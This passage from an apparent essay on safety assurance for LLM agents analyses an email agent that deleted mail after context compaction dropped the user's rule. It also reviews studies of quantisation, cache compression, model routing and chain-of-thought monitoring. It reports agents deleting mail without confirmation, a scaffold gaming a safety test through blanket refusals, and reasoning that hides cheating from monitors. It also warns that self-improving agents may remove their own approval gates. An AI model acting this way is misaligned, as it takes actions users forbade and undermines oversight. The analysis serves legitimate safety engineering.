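GLM broke the rule 7% of the time when it worked from its own summaries and 53% of the time when it worked from summaries by either of the other models. Its low rate therefore came from its summaries, not from caution as an agent. DeepSeek's rate fell from 93% to 13% when GLM wrote its summaries. Chen concludes that violations depend on which model writes the summaries rather than which model acts as the agent.

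That is slightly too strong, because the choice of agent also matters, though less. Averaged over the agents, the rates for the three summarisers are 60%, 9% and 53%. Averaged over the summarisers, the rates for the three agents are 55%, 38% and 29%. The agent matters especially when the rule is probably missing. Given DeepSeek's summaries, Claude broke the rule about a third as often as DeepSeek did. The experiment still does what the causal-role account requires, because it changes one part while holding the others fixed, and the summariser makes most of the difference.

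The effect also depends on the rule. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for a company's own rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for rules against actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's personal data. "Do not delete until I confirm" is closer to the company rules, because deleting mail is a normal task for an email agent and the model is unlikely to refuse it once compaction has removed the instruction.

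### Why task scores don't show the loss

An agent could lose many of its rules when the scaffold compacts its history, without the developer noticing. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), agents spent hours on tasks such as rebuilding a program from its documentation. How early the scaffold compacted the history barely affected task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But the programming task came with three rules against cheating, and on average the first summary dropped about one of them. About two were missing by the tenth summary. Each summary builds on the one before, so a lost rule rarely comes back.

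GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.7 of the three rules per summary, while Opus dropped 0.5. In 44 real coding sessions, the summaries kept 81% of what users had asked for, but they lost 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone, compared with 6% of the requirements about what to build. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent can recover a forgotten build requirement by rereading its own files, while a prohibition often exists only in the conversation.

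Some agents in the study cheated on the programming task, but they began before the first compaction, when the rules were still in view. Someone who looked only at the end of those runs would have found the rules missing and the agents cheating, and might have wrongly concluded that compaction caused the cheating.

The same setting can produce both the saving and the harm. When Chen cut the length allowed for a summary from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Compacting less often could make agents less accurate. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agents compact well before the context window is full because models become less accurate as the context grows. Early compaction gives the compactor a shorter history, which helped in the tests by Wang and colleagues, but it also means more rounds of compaction in which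 a rule can be lost.

### Storing the rules separately

The most promising repair is to preserve the user's constraints separately instead of relying on the compactor to keep them. Wang and colleagues had a small language model read each user message as it arrived, copy any lasting constraint into a separate list, and add the list to the end of every summary. This preserved more than 90% of the constraints in all three kinds of session, and the agent's choices complied with them 93% to 96% of the time. Instructing the compactor to preserve constraints worked less well. In long chats, it raised retention from 1% to 25% for one model and from 3% to 38% for another.

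Chen tested a similar method called constraint pinning, in which the scaffold puts the original rule back after each compaction. This added about 47 tokens each time and reduced violations to 0% for all seven models after ordinary compaction. The agents carried out 99% of the actions that the rules allowed, compared with 90% when the rule was part of the full history, so pinning didn't make them overcautious.

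Both methods work only for rules that someone has stated explicitly. The first method's list also covers only what the user writes, so it would miss a policy that the agent reads in a file. The first method did worst on rules about actions, the kind that protect the mail, preserving 88% of them. Storing a rule also doesn't force the agent to follow it. The agent in the inbox experiment sometimes deleted mail even after a reminder, so a team would still want an approval gate in code.

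A separate store also changes the result of a causal analysis. If the system adds the stored rules to every summary, a compactor that drops them does much less damage, and the store becomes the part that the team must keep working.

### Quantisation

Developers also save money on the model itself through quantisation, which stores each of its weights in fewer bits. Often this means 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the memory needed to about a quarter. Like compaction, quantisation can cause harm that ordinary scores don't show. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 versions of six small models. In nine of them, text quality held steady or improved while the rate of refusing harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Most of the nine used one of two popular 4-bit methods, AWQ or GPTQ. Four milder formats changed the refusal rate by less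 than 3 points in every model.

Quantization can weaken or strengthen a model's safeguards. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that one 4-bit model was more likely to continue a harmful reply when someone had written the first few words for it. Another complied with 35% of attempts to get round its safeguards, down from 45%, but it also refused more harmless requests. A third model showed no significant change, and neither did any of the 8-bit versions or the first two models in another common 4-bit format.

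Kaya then added random errors of the same size to the weights of the two models that had changed. These errors moved refusal up or down by a few points, but the changes averaged close to zero. Reversing the real rounding errors, however, reversed their effect. So the harm depended on which weights the rounding moved and in which direction, and a developer couldn't predict it from the number of bits.

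For the inbox agent, calling tools correctly matters more than refusal. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that quantising customer-service agents to 4 bits didn't significantly change the final score in any of ten combinations of model and task. In one combination, though, the share of tool calls that named a tool the agent didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The score stayed flat because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per session. With a limit of two, the gap in success between the original and the 4-bit agent grew from 1.3 points to 16.7.

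A second case showed a much smaller rise, and the other eight showed no significant one. *AgentProv* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for tool selection, with no detectable change in two models at 8 bits and a change in one of them at 4 bits. A call to a missing tool usually does nothing, and the agent can try again, but an agent that deletes the wrong message may not get a second try. A benchmark that lets agents recover from errors is therefore a poor guide to the risk of such mistakes.

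### Compressing the attention cache

A language model stores intermediate results for each token it reads so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new word. This attention cache, or KV cache, grows with the context, and a developer can save memory by discarding some of it. The model then works without part of what it has read, much as it does after compaction, although the text of the conversation stays the same.

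*The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) found that when a prompt contains several instructions, compression can make a model ignore some of them. As a result, models revealed system prompts (the developer's instructions) that they had been told to keep secret. Spreading the losses evenly across the instructions reduced the problem. According to *AnchorKV* (2026), developers have tested compression methods almost entirely for accuracy.

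In another experiment, compressing the cache hardly changed the model's safety but caused a monitor to show a false decline. *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model on 200 harmful requests, with and without discarding 70% of the cache. A trained classifier found that the model refused 99.0% of the requests before compression and 99.5% after. A simpler monitor, which looked for stock phrases of refusal, showed a fall from 98.0% to 80.5% because the model was refusing in different words. Where the two disagreed, a human reader agreed with the classifier in 53 of 56 cases.

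On a second set of requests, the classifier did show a small fall, from 97.0% to 92.5%. Neither measure fell with a compression method that was more selective about what it discarded. A team that checked only whether compression makes the model more harmful would have missed the false reading from a monitor that the team might rely on for decisions.

### Routing to cheaper models

A router sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry both use routing, and that existing routers treat each request in isolation. This looks risky for the inbox agent because "Yes, carry on" seems like an easy request, but the right response depends on an instruction from 150 messages earlier, which a cheap model might be worse at following.

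The evidence that routing causes harm is less direct than the evidence for compaction or quantisation. *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (2026) points out that earlier routers use a single measure of quality and ignore security, although models differ widely in how well they resist attacks. *RADE* (2026) proposes that routing should also depend on how severe a failure would be. These are good reasons to expect harm, but not measurements of how often routing causes it. Routing can also lower the cost of a safeguard. *MultiTurnRoute* describes SafeRoute, which keeps accuracy high while sending most inputs to a small safety model and only the hard ones to a large one.

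Under the causal-role account, whether any of these efficiency parts is safety-relevant can depend on the version. One 4-bit copy of a model may refuse far fewer harmful requests than the original, while another behaves almost identically. A team can only tell which it has by comparing the copy with the original, and until then it has to treat the conversion as possibly safety-relevant.

### Did the compactor fail?

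A compaction summary may contain everything the agent needs to continue its task but omit the user's rule. The compactor's developers could reasonably say that it worked. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-generated entry in an AI incident monitor, classifies Yue's case as a malfunction because the agent ignored a rule its user had set. Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and blamed her own overconfidence. These judgments depend on different standards for what should have happened.

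Some tests count a part as safety-relevant if its failure would be dangerous. The result of such a test depends on the standard for failure, because a part fails only if it doesn't do what somebody wants or requires it to do. So a test based on failure relies on purpose, even when lawmakers offer it as an alternative to a test of purpose.

The two routes of an either-route test are still distinct, because the purpose that defines a failure may be unrelated to safety. The gas appliance's combustion optimiser, for example, is meant to save energy. The harder cases are parts that cause harm while doing their job well.

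### The part's specification

The compactor's prompt is the closest thing it has to a specification, and prompts differ in whether they mention constraints. Wang and colleagues reproduce Anthropic's default prompt, which asks for a summary that provides "continuity", including the current state, next steps and anything else that would help. It doesn't mention constraints. A summary that drops the instruction "do not delete until I confirm" arguably meets this specification, since the agent can continue its task.

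A broken compactor could even be safer than a working one by this standard, because if the summary lost the task along with the rule, the agent would have no list of messages to delete. Other faults, such as a garbled list, could still endanger the mail. An either-route test might therefore include the compactor because of those faults, but a team that tested only for them would never look for missing rules.

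OpenClaw's prompt, by contrast, has a heading for constraints and preferences, with an instruction to list any the user mentioned. In the inbox experiment, which used this prompt, the compactor dropped the rule in 15 of 20 summaries, so it did not meet its own specification. If Yue's agent used the same prompt and her account is right, her compactor failed too. This weakens the common explanation that compactors lose rules because nobody told them to keep rules. Salle and colleagues also told their models to keep constraints, but the models still dropped many.

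If a component is judged by its specification, improving the specification can make the component count as failing more often. Adding a sentence about constraints to Anthropic's prompt made the summaries in long chats safer, because they kept 25% or 38% of the constraints instead of 1% or 3%. But a missing constraint arguably wasn't a failure before the change, whereas afterwards the same compactors failed 75% and 62% of the time.

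A request to keep constraints doesn't necessarily give the compactor a safety purpose. The developer may have included it so that the agent would remember, for example, that a user prefers metric units. On the design-purpose account, the compactor is safety-relevant only if someone included the request at least partly to prevent harm.

The selected-effects theory also offers a standard for malfunction, based on why developers kept a compactor or trained it in a certain way. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains a model to write summaries and carry out tasks together. The method improved scores on coding tasks, and the developers of the GLM-5.2 model used it in training. If the training rewards only finished tasks, it favours summaries that help to finish them, and preserving a user's prohibition becomes a function of the compactor only where doing so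 also helps to finish tasks. By this standard, a dropped rule is usually not a malfunction.

### What the user could reasonably expect

Yue gave her instruction in plain words, and the agent had followed the same instruction for weeks on her test inbox. Most people would expect the instruction to hold until they changed it, and by this standard the agent failed. Fortune (2026) asked what hope there was for everyone else if a director at Meta had trouble with compaction.

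But users' expectations apply to the agent as a whole. Someone who has never heard of compaction has no expectations about the compactor, and she would be just as unhappy if the compactor had kept the rule and the model had ignored it. An investigator has to trace the rule's deletion to the compactor before concluding that the compactor failed, so a failure test still requires causal analysis.

Expectations also change with experience. After enough stories like Yue's, a reasonable user might expect agents to forget instructions, and forgetting them would no longer count as a failure. It would be strange if a part became less relevant to safety because its faults were well known. A regulator could avoid this by asking what users are entitled to expect, but someone would have to decide that, and the answer would work much like a safety requirement.

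### The system's safety requirement

The inbox agent must not delete a message without the user's confirmation. An unconfirmed deletion breaks this safety requirement regardless of what the compactor's prompt contains or what the user knows about compaction. This requirement is a better standard for finding dangerous parts because it starts from the harm.

The requirement applies to the whole system, though, so someone has to decide what each part is responsible for. If the team relied entirely on the approval gate, only the gate failed. If the team also required the compactor to copy standing instructions, both failed. The inbox experiment had no gate, and its only protection was an instruction to the model. After compaction, that instruction was often missing from the model's context, so blaming the model alone would be unreasonable.

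The table applies each account to a compactor that has dropped the rule in an agent with an imperfect gate.

| Standard | Did the compactor fail? | Design-purpose account | Causal-role account | Either-route test | System-level view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specification that asks only for continuity | No | Not safety-relevant | Safety-relevant | Safety-relevant only if some other fault endangers the mail | An accident in which the compactor worked as specified |
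| The user's reasonable expectation | The agent did, and the compactor did if the loss is traced to it | Not safety-relevant unless the developer adopts the expectation as a safety requirement | Safety-relevant | Safety-relevant once someone traces the loss to the compactor | The agent as a whole broke a constraint |
| A safety requirement to preserve standing instructions | Yes | Safety-relevant | Safety-relevant | Safety-relevant by both routes | The compactor broke a constraint that the analysis assigned to it |

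There is no disagreement in the last row, but only because a team has already noticed the danger and written a requirement for the compactor. The first row is the relevant one for parts nobody has worried about yet. In that row, the design-purpose account excludes the compactor, and the either-route test may exclude it too.

### A test that doesn't mention failure

The causal-role account gives the same answer in every row because it doesn't require classifying any of the part's behaviour as a failure. It does require a baseline to compare the behaviour with. The probabilistic definition used the part behaving "normally" as the baseline, which is a problem if "normally" means "usually".

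In the inbox experiment, the compactor usually dropped the rule. The agent deleted mail in 30% of all sessions and in 37% of those without the rule. If we treat these rates as causal estimates, a compactor that always dropped the rule would raise the risk by only 7 percentage points above normal. With a threshold of 10 points, dropping the rule would not make the compactor safety-relevant. The more often a part normally does something dangerous, the less that behaviour raises the risk above normal.

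Comparing the part's best and worst behaviour avoids this. The rate was 8% with the rule in the summary and 37% without it, a difference of 29 points. This may overstate the effect, since the summaries that kept the rule may have been better in other ways. Putting the rule back by hand lowered the rate from 30% to 13%, still a difference of 17 points.

The "best" behaviour can be defined without reference to what the part is supposed to do, though a critic could object that the two are the same. Someone has to decide that keeping every rule is among the behaviours to consider, but they can base that decision on what engineers can build, whether or not anyone ever wanted this compactor to keep rules. The experiments with separate lists of constraints show that keeping every rule is feasible.

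Purpose still helps determine what counts as a hazard. An unconfirmed deletion is a harm because the user wanted to decide what happened to her mail. But that purpose is the user's and applies to the whole agent, so a developer can't take the compactor off the list by writing a narrower specification for it. For the same reason, an either-route test could cover any part whose "behaviour" endangers people or property, instead of only those whose "failure" does. The compactor would then qualify even when it follows its prompt exactly. Many parts that are dangerous in normal use, such as the email tool, would also qualify, so the test would need a threshold to keep the list short.

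## Parts with no clear design purpose

The compactor's builder could say in one sentence what the compactor is for, but nobody could do that for the inbox agent's model, because its habits came from training rather than a specification. A part's purpose is also unclear when people start using it for something new, or when a program designs the scaffold. The causal-role account applies to all of these parts as it does to any other, because it relies only on tests. The design-purpose account requires another source of purpose, and selection is the obvious candidate.

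### Does training count as selection?

Philosophers have applied selected-effects theories to neural networks mainly to find out whether a language model's internal states can represent anything. A state can misrepresent the world only if it has a function, something it is supposed to do. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) explains how selection and learning could give a state such a function. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as artificial selection. On this view, the function of a configuration of weights depends on how it helped to reduce the loss, the number that measures the model's errors.

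The analogy fits some kinds of training better than others. *Learning and Selection* (2008), which is about learning in people and animals, adapts a definition of selection from David Hull and colleagues. Selection requires repeated cycles of copying and variation, in which the way a variant interacts with its environment affects how often it is copied. Learning seems to qualify when a pigeon gets food whenever it pecks a button, because the pigeon tries many behaviours and repeats the one that produces food. The paper concludes that many other kinds of learning don't qualify.

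Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, resembles the pigeon's case. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, describe a simple version in which a learner picks responses at random, in proportion to their weights, and adds weight to any response that succeeds. Suppose that refusing a harmful request has weight 2 and complying has weight 8, so the learner refuses 20% of the time. If each refusal adds 1 and complying adds nothing, the learner refuses 27% of the time after one rewarded refusal (3/11) and 80% after thirty (32/40). On average, the probability *p*ᵢ of a response with payoff *u*ᵢ changes by an amount roughly proportional to

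*p*ᵢ(*u*ᵢ − *ū*),

where *ū* is the average payoff. Biologists use the same expression to describe how a type with fitness *u*ᵢ spreads through a population. Real training is messier, because a model's responses share billions of weights and rewarding one response also changes others.

Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, fits the definition less well. At each step, a program works out how to change every weight to reduce the error, and moves the weights slightly in that direction:

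*θ*ₙₑᵥᵥ = *θ* − *η*∇*L*(*θ*),

where *θ* stands for the weights, *L* for the loss and *η* for the size of the step. Each version of the model is a modified copy of the one before, but it has no rivals. Garson's theory requires rivals, so on that theory pre-training gives the model's dispositions no functions, unless they count as rivals for the network's limited capacity. Wright's formula requires only that a disposition is there because of what it does, which pre-training seems to satisfy.

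This disagreement matters less for safety than it might seem, because pre-training favours accurate prediction on either theory. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) suggests that it is hard to identify a function in pre-training that is directed at things in the world, since the task is usually just to predict missing words. If a model with no other training convincingly completes a half-written phishing email, it is doing what its training selected for.

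### Is refusal a safety function?

Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests after pre-training. One method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's replies and training makes the preferred kinds more likely. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that pre-training favours probable continuations, whereas RLHF tends to select against inappropriate replies because they are inappropriate. If raters mark down instructions for poisoning someone, training selects for a disposition to refuse to give them, while refusing to answer harmless questions about rat poison is probably a by-product.

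However, the habit of refusing persists because raters score refusals highly, not because refusals prevent harm. Nobody acts on the replies during training, so no refusal prevents a poisoning. On a strict selected-effects reading, the habit's function is therefore to satisfy the raters, and a dangerous reply that they mistakenly rated highly would also perform that function.

Refusal can be called a safety function by appeal to Millikan's derived functions, since the developers rewarded refusals in order to prevent harm and the habit gets its function from their intention. This seems right, but it means that the function comes mostly from the developers' intention and very little from the selection inside training. Selection can also happen between models. If a company releases several versions and keeps the one that causes the fewest incidents, it has selected that version partly for the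 harm its refusals prevented.

A small model can learn to refuse by training on a larger model's refusals, even if nobody has ever rated the small model's own replies. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) proves that a model trained to predict text from a filtered collection learns the filtered pattern, provided it is flexible enough to represent it. This is because the average loss, −Σ *q*(*x*) log *p*(*x*), is lowest when the model's probabilities *p* match the text's probabilities *q*. Millikan could say that the small model's habit of refusing has a function because it copies something selected, but the habit has no function under a theory that requires selection among the small model's own dispositions.

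Training can include a selection step that isn't what changes the model, so someone who knows only that the method selects answers may credit the wrong cause. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) studied methods that score a model's candidate answers for consistency and use the scores to choose what to train on. Misbehaviour fell about as much, and sometimes more, when there was no choice between candidates. In one such case it fell by 22%. The main cause appears to have been a shift in the training data.

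For the inbox agent, the habit of refusing harmful requests matters less than the habit of following standing instructions. Developers may reward following instructions mainly because people like assistants that do what they ask. If so, the habit has no safety purpose, and on the design-purpose account there is no reason to examine it when investigating unconfirmed deletions. To find out whether it has a safety purpose, an investigator would need the instructions to raters, the reward criteria and the developer's reasons for releasing this version, which outsiders rarely have. On the causal-role account, the model is safety-relevant if unconfirmed deletions become much more likely when the habit is weaker. Anyone who can run the agent with different models can get evidence about that.

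### Written reasoning as a co-opted part

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls research at OpenAI in mid-2023 that convinced him the company could scale up the training of such models, and he describes the work as unlocking a capability. Developers now also use the chain of thought for oversight, by having another model read it for signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, this can work far better than watching only actions and outputs.

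The reasoning can become less useful for oversight without any part breaking. Suppose the inbox agent has a monitor that reads its reasoning and blocks harmful plans. The model writes down 95% of its harmful plans and the monitor recognises 90% of those, so it stops 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5% of all harmful plans. The developer then installs a better model, which can work out more plans without writing them down and records only 60% of the harmful ones. The monitor still recognises 90% of the plans it can read, but it now stops only 54% of all harmful plans and misses 46%, up from 14.5%.

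Real systems seem to be moving in this direction. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the trend to ordinary improvements. Models that predict text better can reason more without writing their reasoning down, and reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they write. These abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but the researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become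 more intelligent.

Selection may also weaken oversight by accident. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes developers who use a model's written reasoning to find tasks on which it cheats, and then fix those tasks. Over many training runs, this could select for cheating that the reasoning doesn't reveal, because developers wouldn't find and fix the tasks where it occurs.

### When reliance becomes a purpose

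Grzankowski and colleagues hold that a new use gives a thing a new function only if that use guides how the thing develops. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. When children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. WD-40 was designed to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but Grzankowski and colleagues see little evidence that the company has changed the basic product to lubricate better, so they don't count lubrication as its function.

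Written reasoning resembles WD-40 if developers shape it only for performance while others read it for oversight. A training stage that Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose would make it more like Play-Doh. It rewards reasoning *C* for being informative about the model's output *Y*, as measured by their mutual information,

*I*(*C*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*C*),

where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the output and *H*(*Y*|*C*) is the uncertainty left after reading the reasoning. If the agent is equally likely to delete or keep a message, *H*(*Y*) is one bit. Reasoning that settles the matter carries one bit of information, and reasoning that has no bearing on it carries none. Bakker and Anwar tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. If a developer adopted this stage for the sake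 of oversight, the reasoning would have a safety purpose.

OpenAI's practice is a harder case because the company relies on monitorability but deliberately avoids training for it. It calls monitorability "a core pillar" of its safety cases, but tries not to grade written reasoning during reinforcement learning because it expects that enough such grading would make the reasoning less monitorable. After discovering that it had accidentally graded some models' reasoning, OpenAI found no clear harm and kept its policy of avoiding such grading.

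This policy could still give the reasoning a safety purpose, because a use can guide development when a developer rejects changes that would interfere with it. If WD-40's manufacturer rejected a formula that was better at displacing water because it was a worse lubricant, lubrication would help to explain the current formula. A better test than re-optimisation is whether the part would be different, or absent, if nobody used it for safety. Developers would probably keep written reasoning for its performance alone, so oversight could explain why the reasoning stays readable even though it may not explain why the reasoning exists.

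The best evidence that a developer keeps a model's reasoning readable for safety is that the developer has given something up to do so. For example, OpenAI describes how a developer could use a smaller model that reasons for longer. Such a model can be as capable as a larger one and easier to monitor, but it takes more computation. A written requirement to keep the reasoning readable would also be evidence, if it constrained which models the developer released. A developer who praised monitorability in a safety case and then switched to a model with less readable reasoning to save money would be relying on the reasoning without keeping it for safety.

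On the causal-role account, a team would compare how much harm the monitor prevents with and without access to the reasoning. If the difference is small, the team also needs to know why. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) breaks monitoring into a chain of five conditions, including that the monitor catches the harm, and gives each its own indicator. When several indicators raise a warning together, the earliest failed condition in the chain shows where monitoring first failed. If nobody can make the reasoning useful again, it would no longer count as safety-relevant on the causal-role account, even if the developer still kept it for oversight.

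### Scaffolds found by search

A program can also design a scaffold by trying many versions and keeping the best. Rosser and Foerster (2025), in *AgentBreeder*, built a system that does this with safety as one of its objectives. It starts with seven scaffolds designed by people and repeats these steps:

1. It scores each new scaffold on a capability test and a safety test.
2. It groups scaffolds with similar names and code.
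3. In each group it finds the Pareto front, the scaffolds that no other scaffold in the group matches on both scores and beats on at least one.
4. A language model alters one of these scaffolds, or combines two, to produce new ones.

In "blue" mode, the system searched for scaffolds that were both capable and safe, producing ten new scaffolds in each of 20 generations. Rosser and Foerster ran it three times with different capability tests and report an average relative safety gain of 79.4% over the best starting scaffold, which gave safe answers to 40.8% of the harmful prompts. The table shows the scaffold chosen from each run, with the best starting scaffold's capability score in brackets.

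| Capability test | Safe answers | Gain in safety | Capability score | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 86.0% | 111% | 62.0 (78.0) | 83.6% |
| General knowledge | 84.4% | 107% | 84.0 (81.6) | 76.0% |
| Graduate-level science | 49.2% | 21% | 36.8 (32.4) | 86.8% |

The gain in the science run was much smaller than the average. Rosser and Foerster also conclude that the scaffolds kept or improved their capability, but the scaffold chosen from the reading run scored 16 points below the best starting scaffold.

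The safest scaffold in the science run is missing from the table because it gamed the test. It gave safe answers 95.2% of the time, but its helpfulness was only 49.6%. Rosser and Foerster found that such scaffolds could score well by answering "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" to anything outside their domain. The search favoured this behaviour because it raised the safety score, so on a selected-effects reading its function is to raise the score, which it does very well, even though the designers wanted something else. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) tries to prevent this by building only on scaffolds that still complete their tasks, and then evolves new attacks to expose weaknesses in the robust ones.

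A search that selects for harm can also produce a safe scaffold as a by-product. In "red" mode, the search rewarded capability and unsafe answers, though nobody told the language model to make scaffolds unsafe. The most harmful scaffold it produced gave unsafe answers 81.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the worst starting scaffold, a difference within the margin of error. The most capable scaffold it produced gave unsafe answers only 26.0% of the time, far less often than any starting scaffold.

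Other systems select for task scores alone. Rosser and Foerster built on one of these, Automated Design of Agentic Systems. When they stopped selecting for safety in their search, safety scores rose only modestly. But the safety test used harmful requests, so it wouldn't show whether a scaffold had started to lose users' standing instructions.

The search also scores whole scaffolds, so a part can survive just because the rest of its scaffold scores well. Biologists call this hitchhiking when it happens to genes. Suppose a search for high task scores and low costs redesigns the inbox agent's scaffold, and the winning scaffold copies the user's conditions to the top of every summary. The copying may have raised the scores, or it may be a hitchhiker. Either way, nobody chose it for safety, so it isn't safety-relevant on the design-purpose account until somebody decides to keep it for that reason.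 The causal-role account counts it as safety-relevant if it makes enough difference to unconfirmed deletions.

A tester can investigate both questions by removing the part and measuring task scores and unconfirmed deletions. Lower task scores would suggest that the search selected the part for its effect on them, and more deletions would show that the part affects the hazard. The search log may reveal that a part raised scores in an early generation, even if it has since become redundant. In blue mode, the log could also show that the language model added a part in response to an instruction to improve safety. That part would arguably have a safety purpose even if it did nothing, like the disconnected monitor.

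### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

Some agents do the searching themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, represents an agent as a pair consisting of the model's weights and the scaffold. The agent changes the scaffold and leaves the weights alone, guided by signals such as task success and cost. The procedure for making changes is part of the scaffold, so the agent can rewrite that too. A new version usually has to pass a check, such as software tests or safety tests, before it replaces the old one.

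The choice of tests affects what the process selects for. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) tested only capability, though it suggests adding safety tests that each version must pass before it can produce the next. Safe behaviour would then help to explain why a version survived. If the tests cover only capability, a safeguard in the latest version may just be left over from code that a person wrote, and nothing in the process protects it.

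*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns that an agent may remove safety restrictions written into its scaffold. An inbox agent that selected changes for speed could delete its own approval gate because waiting for confirmation takes time. To avoid this, the researchers keep their safeguards where the agent can't edit them and recommend reviewing the evolved code before anyone uses it. If reviewers also record why they accept each part, their records provide the evidence required to apply the design-purpose account.

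In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), the agents and the evaluators that judge them evolve together, and only the scoring and the software that runs the search stay fixed. When a better evaluator replaces an old one, the system erases the records that depended on the old one. A part could then have a selected function that nobody can look up, because the judgements that favoured it are gone. A causal test of the current scaffold would still work, but its result might no longer hold after the next rewrite.

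## What each account puts inside the assurance scope

The table below classifies the inbox agent's eight parts for one hazard, a single unconfirmed deletion. It covers accidental faults but not attacks. For this table, a part is in scope on the causal-role account if changing its behaviour can shift the probability of the hazard by more than 0.01.

| Part | Design-purpose account | Causal-role account | Either-route test |
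|---|---|---|---|
| Model | No: it is there to sort the mail | Yes: if it ignores the instruction, only the gate is left | Yes: ignoring a visible instruction is a dangerous failure |
| Standing instruction | Yes: the user wrote it to prevent deletions | Yes: without it, the model proposes them | Yes: it has a safety purpose |
| Compactor | No: it is there to save tokens | Yes: it can remove the instruction | Yes, if dropping a rule counts as a failure |
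| Email tool | No: it is there to act on the mailbox | Yes: it can delete the wrong message | Yes: deleting the wrong message is a dangerous failure |
| Approval gate | Yes: it is there to block unconfirmed deletions | Yes: it is the last barrier | Yes: by both routes |
| Monitor | Yes: it is there to expose misbehaviour | No: it reports a deletion only afterwards | Yes: it has a safety purpose |
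| Response cache | No: it is there to save cost | No, unless it can return an old confirmation | No, unless it can return an old confirmation |
| Display formatter | No: it is there to make results readable | No: it can't delete mail or confirm a deletion | No: it has no safety purpose, and its failure can't cause this hazard |

The design-purpose list has three parts and the causal-role list has five. The either-route list has five or six, depending on the compactor.

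The email tool deserves more attention than it received in the earlier fault tree, because its failure alone can lose mail. If the gate approves deleting one message and the tool deletes another, the gate can't prevent the loss.

Whether the cache is safety-relevant depends on what it stores. If the gate checks whether the user has confirmed a deletion and the cache returns Monday's "yes", the agent could delete something on Tuesday that the user wanted to keep. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) faced a similar problem in *Authentication in Distributed Systems* with stored security keys that might no longer be valid, and gave each stored entry a limited lifetime.

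On the system-level view, the team would examine routes through the system instead of a list of parts. One route carries the user's rule through the compactor to the model, and another carries her confirmation to the gate. A third carries news of a deletion to her while the mail provider still has a copy. The team would therefore also examine the user, the provider, and whether the formatter shows her everything she is approving.

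This view still needs a system boundary. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *1.1.1 Defining system scope* warns that assurance won't consider anything outside the system's definition, and that others are responsible for it. If the provider is outside the boundary, it could cut its retention period from thirty days to seven without anyone rechecking the agent.

### Consequences for the team's work

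| Activity | Design-purpose account | Causal-role account | Either-route test | System-level view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Whether each safeguard meets its requirement | How much the hazard changes when a part's behaviour changes | Both | Whole sessions with realistic users and mailboxes |
| Documentation | Each safeguard's purpose and owner | The hazard, architecture, range of behaviour and threshold | Purposes and ways of failing | Control structure and constraints |
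| Monitoring in use | Failures of the safeguards | How often summaries keep rules and the model follows them | Both | Losses and near misses, such as deletions the user reverses |
| Change control | Changes to three parts | Changes to five parts or to the architecture | Changes to any part on either list | Any change that could alter an interaction |
| Supplier evidence | From suppliers of safeguards | From suppliers of every listed part, including the model | Both | Results for the combination, or the conditions under which they carry over |

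The accounts differ most over the model. A team using the causal-role account needs to know how often the model breaks a visible instruction, while a team using the design-purpose account has no reason to ask the model's supplier for that number.

Under the causal-role account, the team does not test the monitor unless they add a second hazard, a mailbox being emptied over an afternoon. They then have to examine every part that qualifies for either hazard.

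### Changing the compactor's prompt

Suppose a developer replaces the compactor's prompt to save tokens. The old prompt allowed 500 words and asked for the user's rules. The new one allows 150 words and asks only for the state of the task and the next steps. The chance that a summary drops the standing instruction rises from 0.3 to 0.6. With the earlier figures for the model and the gate, the probability of an unconfirmed deletion becomes

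0.05 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.01) = 0.0302,

or about 302 sessions in 10,000, up from 154. The developer doesn't know this yet, only that the agent uses fewer tokens.

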